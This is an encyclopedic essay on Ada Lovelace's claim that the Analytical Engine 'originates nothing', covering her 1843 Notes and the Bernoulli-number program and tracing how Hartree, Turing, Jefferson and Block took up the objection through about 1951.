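# Lady Lovelace's objection to thinking machines, and its treatment by Turing and Block

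## The claims and the people who made them

Lady Lovelace's objection is an argument against the idea of a thinking machine, on the grounds that a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing named the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He took the argument from a sentence in Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843): "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything."

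The Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an article about it in French in 1842. Lovelace, the daughter of the poet Byron, translated the article into English and added long notes. The translation and notes, published in 1843, were her entire scholarly output, according to *An Enchantress of Number?*, a reassessment of her reputation as a mathematician.

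Lovelace's denial concerns where the Engine's results come from. Her sentence contains nothing about thought, feeling or consciousness, so a reader could accept it while holding almost any view about whether a machine might have a mind.

Lovelace never defined "originate", and the word is easily used in different senses. Turing discussed two variants of the objection, one that a machine never does anything really new and another that it never takes us by surprise. When people credit someone with an idea, they don't quite mean that it is new or surprising. A kaleidoscope shows patterns nobody has seen before, and a thunderstorm can surprise a forecaster, but no one calls either an author. In a stronger sense, to originate a result is to produce one of one's own, not merely to pass on someone else's.

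Lovelace probably meant something close to the stronger sense. In another of her notes she wrote that people could invent an arbitrary rule for a series, set the Engine to work on it, and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". So she expected the machine to produce results that no one had foreseen, but still held that it originated nothing.

### The Engine and its orders

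Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* describes the Engine's two main parts, the store and the mill. The store was a set of columns. Each column was a stack of discs marked with the ten digits and held one number. The mill did the arithmetic. To divide one number by another, the Engine would move both from their columns to the mill, divide them there, and send the answer to a third column.

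Punched cards directed these movements. Babbage took the idea from the Jacquard loom, where holes in pasteboard determine which threads rise and thus the pattern in the cloth. In the Engine, operation cards specified addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and variable cards specified which columns to use.

In Menabrea's account of how the Engine would raise a number to a power, people supply the rule and the starting numbers, and the Engine works out the answer, which is not on any card. For 3 × 2⁴, the numbers 3, 2 and 4 go onto three columns, and a counter starts at 3, one less than the exponent. The Engine multiplies 2 by 2 to get 4, and the counter drops to 2. It multiplies by 2 again to get 8, and the counter drops to 1. A third multiplication gives 16 and brings the counter to zero, so the Engine multiplies 16 by 3 to get 48. A single multiplication card covers all the repeated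 steps, and the same card would work for an exponent of 400.

A set of such orders is a program. Turing explained that programming a machine to carry out an operation means putting into it a table of instructions that will make it do so. The electronic computers he had in mind kept this table in the store, alongside the numbers. Some instructions were conditional, so that the machine would jump to another instruction if a certain place in the store held zero, and otherwise carry on. A programmer can therefore specify what the machine will do in every case without knowing which case will come up.

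Babbage was building a large model of the Engine when he died in 1871, but no one built it at full scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Lovelace was judging the Engine from its design, without ever seeing it run.

### Four claims

Later accounts of the dispute tend to run together four claims that are really separate:

1. A machine originates nothing. A music box plays a tune that somebody composed and somebody else pinned onto the cylinder, and it adds no tune of its own.
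2. A machine does only what people tell it to do. If the author of a payroll program types in the wrong tax rate, the program will deduct the wrong tax from everyone, month after month.
3. Any intelligence in a machine's output belongs to its makers. When a talking doll tells a good joke, the credit goes to whoever wrote the joke.
4. Good performance does not prove an inner life. A recorded voice on a telephone line can apologise warmly for the delay without anyone concluding that the telephone system is sorry.

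Examples of this merging are easy to find. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) presents Lovelace's view as the limit that machines do what people have programmed them to do, and immediately afterward as a lack of originality and creativity. Turing had already gone partway in this direction. Near the end of his paper, he restated the objection as the claim that a machine "can only do what we tell it to do". Lovelace wrote that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order, and her sentence does not include the word "only".

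Someone can believe that machines originate nothing without believing that they always do what they are told. A music box with a bent pin will play a wrong note, a kind of fault that Turing called an error of functioning, but it has still composed nothing. A machine can also produce a new result while following its instructions. A program that computes the digits of π will, if it runs long enough, print a digit that no human has seen. Whether that result is the machine's own is a further question, and pointing to the instructions does not answer it.

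A machine's obedience to its rules also leaves open who deserves the credit for what it does. A chess program can follow its rules exactly and beat the programmer who wrote them. The programmer could not have found the winning moves, so it would be odd to say that the skill in them was the programmer's all along. A defender of the claim about credit needs to explain why supplying the rules is enough, and the fact that the machine followed them does not explain this.

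The step from credit to inner life fails for a different reason. When a child recites a comic poem by heart, the wit is the poet's whether or not the child enjoys it. A person could, without contradiction, credit a robot's designers with every clever thing it does and still take its flinching as proof that it feels pain, though the inference from flinching to pain may be poor. Someone else could call a chess program's moves its own and see no proof in them that winning feels like anything to the program.

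The claim about inner life also differs in kind from the others, because it is about evidence. According to this claim, performance does not settle whether a machine has an inner life. People who start from it often conclude that machines have none, but that is a different claim.

### Behaviour, mechanism and experience

Discussing the last two claims requires two terms from the philosophy of mind. Behaviour is what a system does, including what it would have done with different inputs. Mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour. Menabrea's article illustrates the difference with two ways the Engine could obtain π. It could calculate the value from a formula or take it ready-made from a card. The same digits would end up on the same column either way, so an observer who saw only the column could not tell which method the Engine had used.

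"Mind" also needs to be divided into intelligence and experience. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, rather than the everyday sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Experience is what it feels like to be in a state, such as the hurting of a toothache or the look of red. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. Whether a machine reasons is a separate question from whether it has experiences, and evidence on one may be worth little on the other.

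Behaviourism is the view that having a mental state consists in being disposed or able to behave in certain ways. To want an ice cream, on this view, is to be disposed to do things like take one when somebody offers it. The standard difficulty, which Block credits to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that what people do depends on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will not take it if he thinks it is axle grease and the offer is a joke, so the behaviourist cannot explain the desire without also mentioning a belief.

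Functionalism accepts this and builds it into the definition. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, to outputs and to other mental states. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), explains the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
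| A nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| A dime goes in | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table fully defines S1 and S2. S1 is the state in which a nickel only moves the machine to S2, and S2 is the state in which a nickel produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. This description holds whether the machine uses gears or relays. Block adds that no functionalist believes a Coke machine wants anything. Functionalists propose that pain, belief and desire are states of this general sort in a vastly more complicated table.

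Behaviourists and functionalists respond differently to the claim about inner life. A consistent behaviourist has to reject it once the performance is long and varied enough to establish the right dispositions, because behaviourism leaves nothing further to prove. A functionalist can agree that performance alone is not enough, because systems with different internal organisation might produce the same outputs. But the functionalist expects that organisation to settle the question, while a more thorough sceptic does not.

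### Who held what

Menabrea held that the Engine did not think and only obeyed, calling it "simply an automaton which acts according to the laws imposed upon it". Lovelace held that the Engine originated nothing but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She did not mention feeling in the sentence where she said this.

Turing did not accept that any of the four claims ruled out thinking machines. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test by typed conversation, and then answered nine objections to his view. He numbered Lady Lovelace's objection and the argument from consciousness separately, so he at least saw that they were different, though he thought critics who began with the first often fell back on the second.

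Turing took his version of the argument from consciousness from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester. In his lecture *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), Jefferson refused to grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". This is the claim about inner life. Jefferson also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief, which is a claim about what machines are and not only about what their poems prove. In the passage Turing quoted, Jefferson asserted this without arguing for it.

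Block argued in 1978 that a system might share a person's functional organisation without having any experience. In a 1981 paper he argued that a system might hold a sensible conversation and have no intelligence. He was defending what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

Block's 1981 paper never names Lovelace, but it answers an objection that resembles her claim. Block imagined a machine that looks up replies its programmers wrote in advance, and he said that all the intelligence it shows is theirs. The objection is that one could say the same of any intelligent machine. Block replied that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did so much to produce it. He added in a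 footnote that the look-up machine would be no more intelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers, because its fault is that it does so little processing.

Block therefore opposes the general version of the claim about credit, that machines merely exhibit the intelligence of their programmers. Anyone who cites him in support of it has mistaken an objection he discusses for his own thesis.

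### The texts in order

The dates cause some confusion, mostly because Lovelace's notes were published with an older article. *Defining Computer Art* (2020), for example, dates her remarks to 1842, the year of Menabrea's French text. Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) is the source for the entries below on the Manchester discussions and on Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked on calculating machines.

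- October 1842: Menabrea publishes his article in a Geneva journal, drawing on lectures that Babbage gave in Turin in 1840.
- 1843: Lovelace's translation appears in London with her notes, which she signs "A.A.L."
- November 1946: Hartree writes to *The Times* about the new computing machines.
- June 1949: Jefferson gives his lecture, and a book by Hartree brings Lovelace's words back into discussion.
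- October and December 1949: Turing debates minds and machines with colleagues at Manchester University.
- October 1950: Turing's paper appears in the philosophy journal *Mind*.
- 1978: Block publishes *Troubles with Functionalism*.
- 1981: Block publishes *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

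## What Menabrea and Lovelace wrote in 1842 and 1843

Menabrea wrote three times that the Engine was not a thinking being, each time to explain why it could not do a particular job. Lovelace translated all three remarks. She put a footnote next to one and attached Note G, the source of the objection, to another, so her claims are easier to follow alongside his.

Menabrea began by dividing mathematical work into two parts. One follows fixed laws, and he called it mechanical because moving matter can carry it out. The other needs reasoning. As Menabrea understood it, Babbage planned to give the mechanical part to a machine and leave the reasoning to people.

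### Guessing, recognising and interpreting

In 1842, Menabrea wrote that the Engine is "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". Once people have put in the starting numbers, he explained, it has to carry out every intermediate step by itself, so it cannot work by trial and error. His example is division. Someone dividing 251 by 37 on paper might try 7, find that 7 × 37 is 259, and drop back to 6. Babbage had to find a way to divide without such guesses, and the success of everything else depended on it.

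Menabrea's next example is a fraction built from the squares of even and odd numbers, which approaches π as the number of factors grows. The Engine could calculate the fraction for any finite number of factors, but it could not recognize that the fraction equals π when the number of factors is infinite. That requires interpreting a result that is not obvious, and the Engine "is no thinking being". A person who foresaw the case could supply a card with π on it.

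Menabrea wrote that the Engine cannot work out what formulas and results mean unless someone can express the interpretation itself in the symbols the machine uses. The Engine is therefore "not itself the being that reflects", though one may consider it "the being which executes the conceptions of intelligence".

In all three remarks, thinking means doing something that nobody has reduced to exact steps, and none of them is about feeling. Menabrea also wrote that the cards can reproduce any operation the intellect performs to reach a definite result, as long as people can define the operation precisely. What counts as thinking can therefore change. Division, for example, required guesses until Babbage found a method that didn't.

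### The footnote on "feeling about"

Lovelace thought that Menabrea had overstated the point about guesswork. In a footnote, she wrote that readers should not take it "in too unqualified a manner", because the Engine is sometimes capable of "feeling about to discover which of two or more possible contingencies has occurred" and can then adjust its later course accordingly.

The historian of psychology Christopher Green (2001), in *Charles Babbage, the Analytical Engine*, took this footnote as a comment on the words "not a thinking being". He concluded that Lovelace was willing to say the machine feels in some sense, and he saw a tension between her view and Menabrea's. But in the 1843 printing of Menabrea's paper, the footnote mark comes one sentence earlier, after the claim that the machine must exclude trial and guesswork. Lovelace was correcting that claim about the Engine's methods, and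 she left the sentence about thinking beings as it was.

Lovelace used "feeling" to mean searching, as someone feels for a light switch in the dark. In Note G she described one of the Engine's columns as "feeling for the value of n through means of a subtraction". Green suspected that she meant the Engine's capacity for conditional instructions, and the Note G passage supports this reading. Babbage also wrote "the engine knows" in an 1837 paper that Green quotes, and explained that such language was figurative, a way of avoiding long descriptions of what the parts do.

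The footnote still matters for the dispute about origination because it distinguishes the Engine from a music box, whose pins fix every note in advance. The Engine's next step could depend on a number that nobody knew when the cards were punched.

### The opening of Note G

Lovelace began Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing that interests them, and then undervalue it when they find they have gone too far. She was trying to prevent both mistakes, but people who quote the passage usually leave out this opening, which makes the rest sound like a pure denial.

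Lovelace then wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions" to originate anything. The phrase is closer in meaning to "does not claim to" than to "never could". She comes closest to explaining the statement in the sentences that follow.

Lovelace wrote that the Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". This covers everything people can specify, but it also limits the Engine to calculations whose steps people know. Lovelace did not mean that they must know the answer first, which would make the Engine useless. In Note A she had made the same point about the Engine's powers as a whole, which "need be bounded only by our acquaintance with" the laws of analysis. On this account, the Engine can do more whenever people learn more mathematics.

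Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "can follow analysis" but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Analysis here means the mathematics of functions, equations and series. She meant that the Engine could carry out the procedures of analysis but could not arrive at a relation before a person had supplied it. Her denial covered only analytical truths, and the Engine's design did include a simpler kind of anticipation. The drawings listed at the front of the 1843 printing include a mechanism for carrying tens "by anticipation", and Babbage later wrote, in connection with carrying, of teaching a mechanism to foresee. Lovelace was denying that the Engine could do what a mathematician does when he suspects that two quantities are connected and looks for the proof.

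She went on to say that the Engine's province is to help in "making available what we are already acquainted with". Taken literally, this would rule out new results. *Reading Note G*, an article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, says this conflicts with her suggestion elsewhere that the Engine might compose music. The conflict disappears if "what we are already acquainted with" refers to laws and methods, since someone can know the rule for multiplying without knowing what 7,919 × 6,841 is.

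Lovelace also expected the Engine to affect science indirectly. People would have to rearrange mathematical truths and formulas to suit the machine, and this work would throw subjects "into new lights" and lead to deeper investigation. The machine would prompt discoveries that people then made. Lovelace gave a small example in Note E, where she borrowed the notation of the integral calculus to describe how a group of cards repeats. The symbol that mathematicians used for a sum now also indicated how far the machine should turn its cards back.

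Lovelace left open whether the Engine could follow analysis to its whole extent. She wrote that only the machine's actual existence and experience of its results would settle the question for everyone. She was describing a design and knew that her description might need correcting.

### Music, symbols and unforeseen results

Note A explains why Lovelace thought so highly of the Engine even though she denied that it could originate anything. She saw it as embodying a "science of operations", and she defined an operation as any process that changes how two or more things are related. Numbers are only one example.

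Green connects this with the algebra of her day. Augustus De Morgan, who taught her calculus, was among the mathematicians who argued that algebraic symbols need not stand for quantities. The law a + b = b + a holds for addition, but also if the plus sign means "tied to", because if one thing is tied to another, the second is tied to the first. A machine that combined symbols by such laws could therefore work on anything that obeyed them.

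Lovelace gave music as an example. If the basic relations of pitched sounds could be expressed in the terms of the science of operations, and in a form that suited the Engine's mechanism, she thought the Engine could write "elaborate and scientific pieces of music", however long or complicated. Green argues that she was describing the range of the operations, which could apply to notes as well as numbers, and not predicting machine creativity, as modern readers often think. Her conditions support Green's reading, because people would have to find the relations of harmony and put them into the Engine's notation before it could compose anything. The passage is therefore consistent with Note G. Lovelace did not say whether the resulting piece would belong to the Engine or to whoever wrote the rules.

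Lovelace mentions a thinking machine only once, near the end of the same discussion. She wrote that the Engine establishes a "uniting link" between the operations of matter and the abstract mental processes of mathematics. She added that nobody on record had proposed anything like it, or even thought that it could be built, "any more than the idea of a thinking or of a reasoning machine".

Green has read this sentence in two ways. In his 2001 chapter, he wrote that Lovelace seemed to back away from a literal claim about mind and matter and leave only an analogy. In *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?*, an abridgement of that chapter, he wrote that she apparently meant to raise the possibility of a thinking machine for serious discussion. Her wording is less conclusive than either reading implies. She was discussing how original Babbage's invention was,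 and she said that two ideas were equally missing from the record. She did not say that the Engine was a thinking machine, or that no machine could be one.

Note F deals with results that nobody has yet worked out. Lovelace wrote that the Engine could solve a formula that nobody had solved by hand, provided that people knew the series of operations. She suggested that this might be the machine's greatest value, since some calculations that science needed were too long for anyone to carry out accurately. Her evidence came from the theory of the Moon's motion, where astronomers knew how to calculate the coefficients but couldn't do so reliably. Different astronomers had published values for about 295 coefficients. Their values agreed exactly for only 101, and for 14 they differed even in sign.

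Lovelace mentions inventing arbitrary series for the Engine at the end of the same note. She thought such work would hardly ever be useful and ranked it as "a kind of philosophical amusement".

### Ordering the Engine to compute the Bernoulli numbers

Lovelace ended Note G with a worked example showing how the Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in many mathematical formulas. In a July 1843 letter quoted in *Reading Note G*, she told Babbage that she wanted an example of something the Engine could work out without "human head or hands" having worked it out first.

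The definition comes from a series. In her numbering, which uses only odd subscripts,

x/(eˣ − 1) = 1 − x/2 + B₁x²/2! + B₃x⁴/4! + B₅x⁶/6! + …

Here 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. (Mathematicians now call her B₁, B₃ and B₅ the second, fourth and sixth Bernoulli numbers.) The fraction on the left, turned upside down, has a simple series of its own:

(eˣ − 1)/x = 1 + x/2! + x²/3! + x³/4! + …

A fraction multiplied by its own inverse gives 1. So when someone multiplies the two series together, every term containing a power of x must cancel out. For x², this means that 1/6 − 1/4 + B₁/2 = 0, and B₁ is therefore 1/6. Doing the same for the general even power x²ⁿ, and clearing the factorials, gives the formula that Lovelace chose for the Engine:

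0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The multipliers depend only on n:

- A₀ = −(2n − 1) / (2(2n + 1))
- A₁ = n
- A₃ = 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2) / 24

Each value of n produces one new Bernoulli number from the earlier ones.

| n | Equation | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 = −1/6 + B₁ | B₁ = 1/6 |
| 2 | 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃ | B₃ = −1/30 |
| 3 | 0 = −5/14 + 3 × 1/6 + 5 × (−1/30) + B₅ | B₅ = 1/42 |

Lovelace's printed table lists the Engine's operations for the next case, n = 4, which yields B₇. She assumed that the machine had already found B₁, B₃ and B₅ and stored them on columns. Her table omits the signs of the Bernoulli numbers, but she said the real machine would supply them. Operations 1 to 6 calculate A₀.

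At Operation 7 the Engine subtracts 1 from n and places the answer on a separate column, which works as a counter. Lovelace called this subtraction "feeling for the value of n". If n is 1, the answer is zero and the calculation is finished, because A₀ without its minus sign is B₁. The Engine then stores B₁ and either stops or starts again with n = 2. If the answer is more than zero, the Engine carries on to the next term, and it takes another 1 from the counter each time it completes a term. When n is 4, the counter goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and at zero there are no more terms to add.

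Operations 8 to 12 produce A₁B₁, add it to the total and lower the counter. Operations 13 to 23 do the same for A₃B₃, and can be repeated for every later term because each multiplier comes from the one before it by the same procedure. To get A₃, the Engine multiplies A₁ by (2n − 1)/3 and by (2n − 2)/4. To get A₅, it multiplies A₃ by (2n − 3)/5 and by (2n − 4)/6. From each fraction to the next, the numerator falls by one and the denominator rises by one, so the Engine can reuse a single group of eleven cards by going back to the start of the group. Operation 24 stores the answer, and Operation 25 adds 1 to n, ready for the next Bernoulli number.

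That is why twenty-five operation cards are enough however large n is. Nine suffice for B₁ and fourteen for B₃, and from B₅ onwards the Engine uses all twenty-five. For a larger n, it only repeats the group of eleven more times. In a footnote included in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, an online edition, Lovelace remarked that the Engine could compute millions of these numbers with no change to its arrangements except the regular addition of 1.

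The table also contains a well-known mistake in operation 4, which should divide 2n − 1 by 2n + 1. The column giving the result is correct, but the column listing the numbers to divide reverses them. Carried out as printed, the operation would make A₀ equal −3/2 for n = 1, and B₁ would come out as 3/2, nine times the correct value. Lovelace had conceded in Note A that even if the mechanism was unerring, "the cards may give it wrong orders".

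The example makes her distinction between following and anticipating fairly precise. People supplied the definition, noticed that the terms must cancel, chose this formula from several possible ones and saw that eleven steps would repeat. The equation linking each Bernoulli number to the earlier ones is an analytical relation in her sense, and the cards contain no procedure for finding such relations. The Engine calculates the values and determines, by subtraction, how many times to repeat the steps. Whether this counts as originating the answer depends on what "originating" means. Lovelace used the example to show what the machine could do, and did not argue that its results must always belong to someone else.

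### Babbage's share in the Notes

Historians disagree about how much of this was Lovelace's own. The dispute matters to the objection because Babbage had already written something close to it. In a passage from 1841 that Green quotes, Babbage said that the Engine "cannot invent." He said it had to take the laws it applied from human intellect, and could only perform operations that people could do by hand, though faster and more exactly.

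Green gives Babbage most of the credit. He describes Lovelace as bright but not a serious scientist or mathematician, and thinks the title of first programmer should almost certainly go to Babbage. On his account, Babbage mainly wanted public support from a member of the nobility who might influence the government. The government had paid more than £17,000 towards an earlier calculating machine, the Difference Engine, but had not received a finished machine.

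The Bernoulli example was certainly a joint effort. Lovelace asked Babbage for the data and formulas. In *The Analytical Engine*, a chapter of his autobiography, Babbage recalled that he worked out the algebra to save her the trouble, and that she sent it back after finding a serious mistake. *Reading Note G* accepts that she may not have done the calculation, but credits her with designing how the machine would carry it out. That is a real contribution if the question is who worked out the orders, because an equation does not specify which column a number comes from or when to go back to an earlier card.

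The case for her independence is stronger in Note A. Lovelace wrote there that she did not know whether Babbage had ever seen the Engine as an embodiment of the science of operations, but that the idea had "forcibly occurred" to her. Babbage read the note before publication and asked her not to alter it. He could easily have corrected her if the idea had simply been his. But it was not wholly new to him. Green points out that an unpublished manuscript Babbage wrote in 1821 anticipated much of the new algebra. Both of them knew this way of thinking, and Lovelace may have been the one who applied it to the Engine.

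*Lovelace De Morgan correspondence* (2023) describes itself as apparently the first detailed study of the family papers by historians of mathematics, which means much of the earlier argument about Lovelace's mathematical ability was made without one. De Morgan gave his opinion of her ability in a letter to her mother, Lady Byron, in January 1844, which Zach (2015) reproduces in *De Morgan on Ada Lovelace*. He had kept his praise to phrases like "very good" because he feared that encouragement would lead her to overwork and harm her health. Privately, he thought her power of thinking about mathematics quite out of the ordinary for a beginner. The letter praises her promise as a student but does not establish who had which idea in 1843.

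Babbage and Lovelace probably shared the basic thought behind the objection. Babbage said that the Engine could not invent, and two years later Lovelace, who was working closely with him, said that it did not originate. Her text contains the double warning around the remark and the contrast between following and anticipating. "Lady Lovelace's objection" is a fair enough label for the passage, as long as nobody takes it to mean that she was disagreeing with Babbage.

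### What they said about minds

Other people were more willing to describe Babbage's inventions as thinking. When Lady Byron saw the working model of the Difference Engine in 1833, she called it a "thinking machine", adding "for so it seems". Historians of cognitive science have sometimes gone further and presented Babbage and Lovelace as early believers that thought is a kind of computation.

Green considered three explanations for why Babbage avoided such claims while his associates came close to making them. Babbage might have been running a hidden programme of psychological research, disagreed with his friends but let them speak freely, or thought the claims fanciful and welcomed the publicity. Green found no good evidence for a hidden programme. Babbage usually said that his machines replaced mental work or were analogous to it. His friend and biographer Harry Buxton, who was tempted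 by the idea that reasoning is calculation, admitted that Babbage had left no record of his views on the subject.

A man of science in early Victorian England could ruin his career by declaring that the mind was a mechanism, so Babbage had reason to be cautious. Green thinks that Babbage was also sincerely religious, and sees no need to suppose that he secretly believed the mind was a mechanism. Babbage was interested in the division of labour. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had produced huge mathematical tables by having a few experts choose the formulas and sixty or eighty people do nothing but add and subtract. Babbage saw that a machine could replace the people doing the sums. This shows which tasks he thought he could mechanise, but he could replace those people without having a theory of how they thought.

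Lovelace wrote more freely about the mind, mostly in private. In an essay of January 1841 she described imagination as the faculty that "penetrates into the unseen worlds around us", meaning the worlds of science. She thus saw it as a power of discovery. This is consistent with Note G, where she wrote that the Engine lacks the power to reach truths before we do, though she never drew the connection herself.

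In 1844 she told her friend Woronzow Greig that she hoped to create "a calculus of the nervous system". According to Kristin School's *Ada Lovelace*, this was to be a mathematical model of how the brain gives rise to thoughts and the nerves to feelings. She visited the electrical experimenter Andrew Crosse that year to learn how to carry out experiments, but never produced the model. The project suggests that she expected thoughts and feelings to follow mathematical laws. It does not show that she would have thought a machine obeying the same equations could think, since a model of a process need not reproduce the process itself.

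Another letter from 1844 also makes it harder to see her as a simple opponent of machine minds. *Reading Note G* reports that she wrote to her mother that November, denying that she was her own agent in her scientific work and calling herself "simply the instrument" of divine purposes. Since she was describing herself, she evidently did not think that an instrument must be mindless. But this is religious language in a private letter, and it would be rash to build a theory on it.

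### One engine, all machines or minds

On its narrowest reading, the opening of Note G describes only one design. Lovelace named the Analytical Engine and was correcting exaggerated expectations about it. Her care elsewhere in saying which limits belonged to which machine supports this reading. She wrote that the Difference Engine could only add, while the Analytical Engine could perform all four operations of arithmetic directly. In a footnote to Note G in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, she explained that even the Analytical Engine could handle only finite steps, so it could not handle anything that depended directly on endlessly growing or shrinking quantities.

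A broader reading makes the remark a limit on all machines. Lovelace did not say this, but her reasons lend it some support. The Engine cannot originate anything because people must first know what to order, not because it is made of brass or driven by steam, and the same would seem to be true of any machine that works from instructions. To reach a general law, though, a critic must also assume that whoever supplies the steps deserves the credit for whatever they produce, and that the steps stay as people wrote them. The Engine could choose between courses that people had laid down, but Lovelace never discussed a machine that might acquire new ones from experience.

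The interpretation that Lovelace was making a claim about minds has the least support. The best evidence for it is that she attached Note G to Menabrea's sentence about "the being that reflects". If discovering truths is part of thinking, she denied the Engine one kind of thought, and a reader may fairly say that she did not consider it a reasoner. But she did not repeat Menabrea's phrase or argue for it. She listed what the machine could do for mathematics and what mathematicians would still have to do themselves.

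## How a remark about one engine became a general objection, 1946 to 1951

Douglas Hartree told readers of *The Times* in 1946 that computers do only what people instruct them to do, and Turing was arguing against the claim within four months. Hartree brought Lovelace into the argument in 1949, and her sentence then became the standard way of stating a point that people were already making.

Babbage's design was better known than Lovelace's notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people at Cambridge never forgot his idea of a general-purpose machine, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park sometimes discussed it over meals during the war. But Gonçalves thinks Hartree was the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge Lovelace's work.

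### Hartree and the "electronic brains"

In autumn 1946, Britain's National Physical Laboratory announced the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, an electronic computer that Turing had designed. From then on, newspapers tended to call the new machines "brains" or "electronic brains" (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*).

Hartree disliked the term. In his letter of 7 November, he wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and that the instructions came from their operators. Lovelace had also begun by warning against exaggerated ideas, which helps to explain why her remark later suited him so well.

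Hartree was not hostile to computers. He had recently used ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, and talked about it on the radio that December. Carpenter and Doran (2014) record that he supported Turing's proposal for the ACE when it went to the laboratory's executive committee in March 1946.

Hartree and Turing disagreed about what computers were for. Gonçalves explains in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree emphasised speed of calculation and expected uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing was more interested in biology and cognition, and thought computers might one day outperform people intellectually. The disagreement was also political. Turing asked for "fair play" for machines, while the other side worried that a fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

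### Turing's lecture of 1947

On 20 February 1947, Turing gave a lecture about the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Near the end he mentioned the saying that computers can carry out only the processes people instruct them to carry out. He named nobody, but Gonçalves reads the passage as a reply to Hartree, and the wording is close to that of the letter.

Turing agreed that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake, and that people had so far given machines only jobs they had thought out in detail. But he saw no reason why they should always use machines this way, because a computer could change its own instructions.

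An example from earlier in the lecture shows this on a small scale. To find 1/a without dividing, the machine starts with a guess u and repeatedly replaces it with u + u(1 − au). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496, which approach 0.25. To end the loop, Turing suggested making the machine calculate a quantity that is 0 while 1 − au is still too large, and 1 once it is smaller than 2⁻³¹. The machine adds this quantity to the instruction at the point where the loop either repeats or ends. Since the machine stores instructions as numbers, adding 1 produces a different instruction.

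The programmer has planned that change completely. Turing then imagined a machine whose instructions could alter one another whenever there was good reason, until they were unrecognisable. The machine might still produce the kind of results its makers wanted, but much more efficiently, and they would have to admit that they had not foreseen its progress. Turing compared it to a pupil who learns a great deal from a master and then adds "much more by his own work". He felt that we would have to regard such a machine as showing intelligence.

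Turing knew he was describing only a possibility. He said that letting a machine alter its instructions provides a mechanism for learning but "does not get us very far". He estimated the brain's memory at about ten thousand million binary digits and hoped that a few million would be enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess.

Turing also pointed out that people depend on instruction. He compared a mathematician's training to putting instruction tables into a machine, and argued that even with such training "no man adds very much to the body of knowledge", so it would be unfair to expect a machine to build up a great deal by itself. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a machine must start from nothing to count as intelligent, but it has less force against the view that even a well-taught machine adds nothing of its own.

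### The teacher and the pupil in 1948

In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing answered the objection that a machine's intelligence only reflects its creator's. He compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher might be pleased that his methods had worked, but he would not claim the discoveries unless he had passed them on to the pupil himself.

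In his 1947 lecture, Turing compared a machine to a pupil to illustrate how it might go beyond its original instructions. In 1948 he used the comparison to argue that someone who helps form a mind does not deserve the credit for everything it produces. A critic can reply that pupils can think before they meet their teachers, whereas it is in dispute whether a machine can think at all.

Turing's condition about passing on results is also too generous if it is the whole test. Nobody would have told the Analytical Engine the value of B₇ before it did Lovelace's calculation. By that test, the Engine would deserve the credit for B₇, although it had only followed, step by step, a method that people had written for it.

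Turing added a restriction in a lecture at Manchester in about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes. A teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically built itself into a form the teacher had already chosen. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. So he did not think that a process called "teaching" earned the machine credit unless it left the outcome open.

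Turing had few results from teaching machines in 1948. In a report that year, he described a baby's cortex as an unorganised machine that suitable training could organise, and he had tried to train a simple machine of this kind on paper. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, reports that Turing turned it into a universal machine but admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child. Turing also wrote in the 1948 report that actually producing intelligent machines would probably have some effect on the critics.

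### Hartree's book and Turing's quotation

Hartree quoted Lovelace in *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, which came out in June 1949, the month of Jefferson's lecture. He immediately added that her remark did not rule out building electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. (A conditioned reflex is a response that an animal acquires through experience, as when a dog that keeps hearing a bell before its meals starts to salivate at the bell.) He called the possibility "a stimulating and exciting question", but wrote that machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem capable of it.

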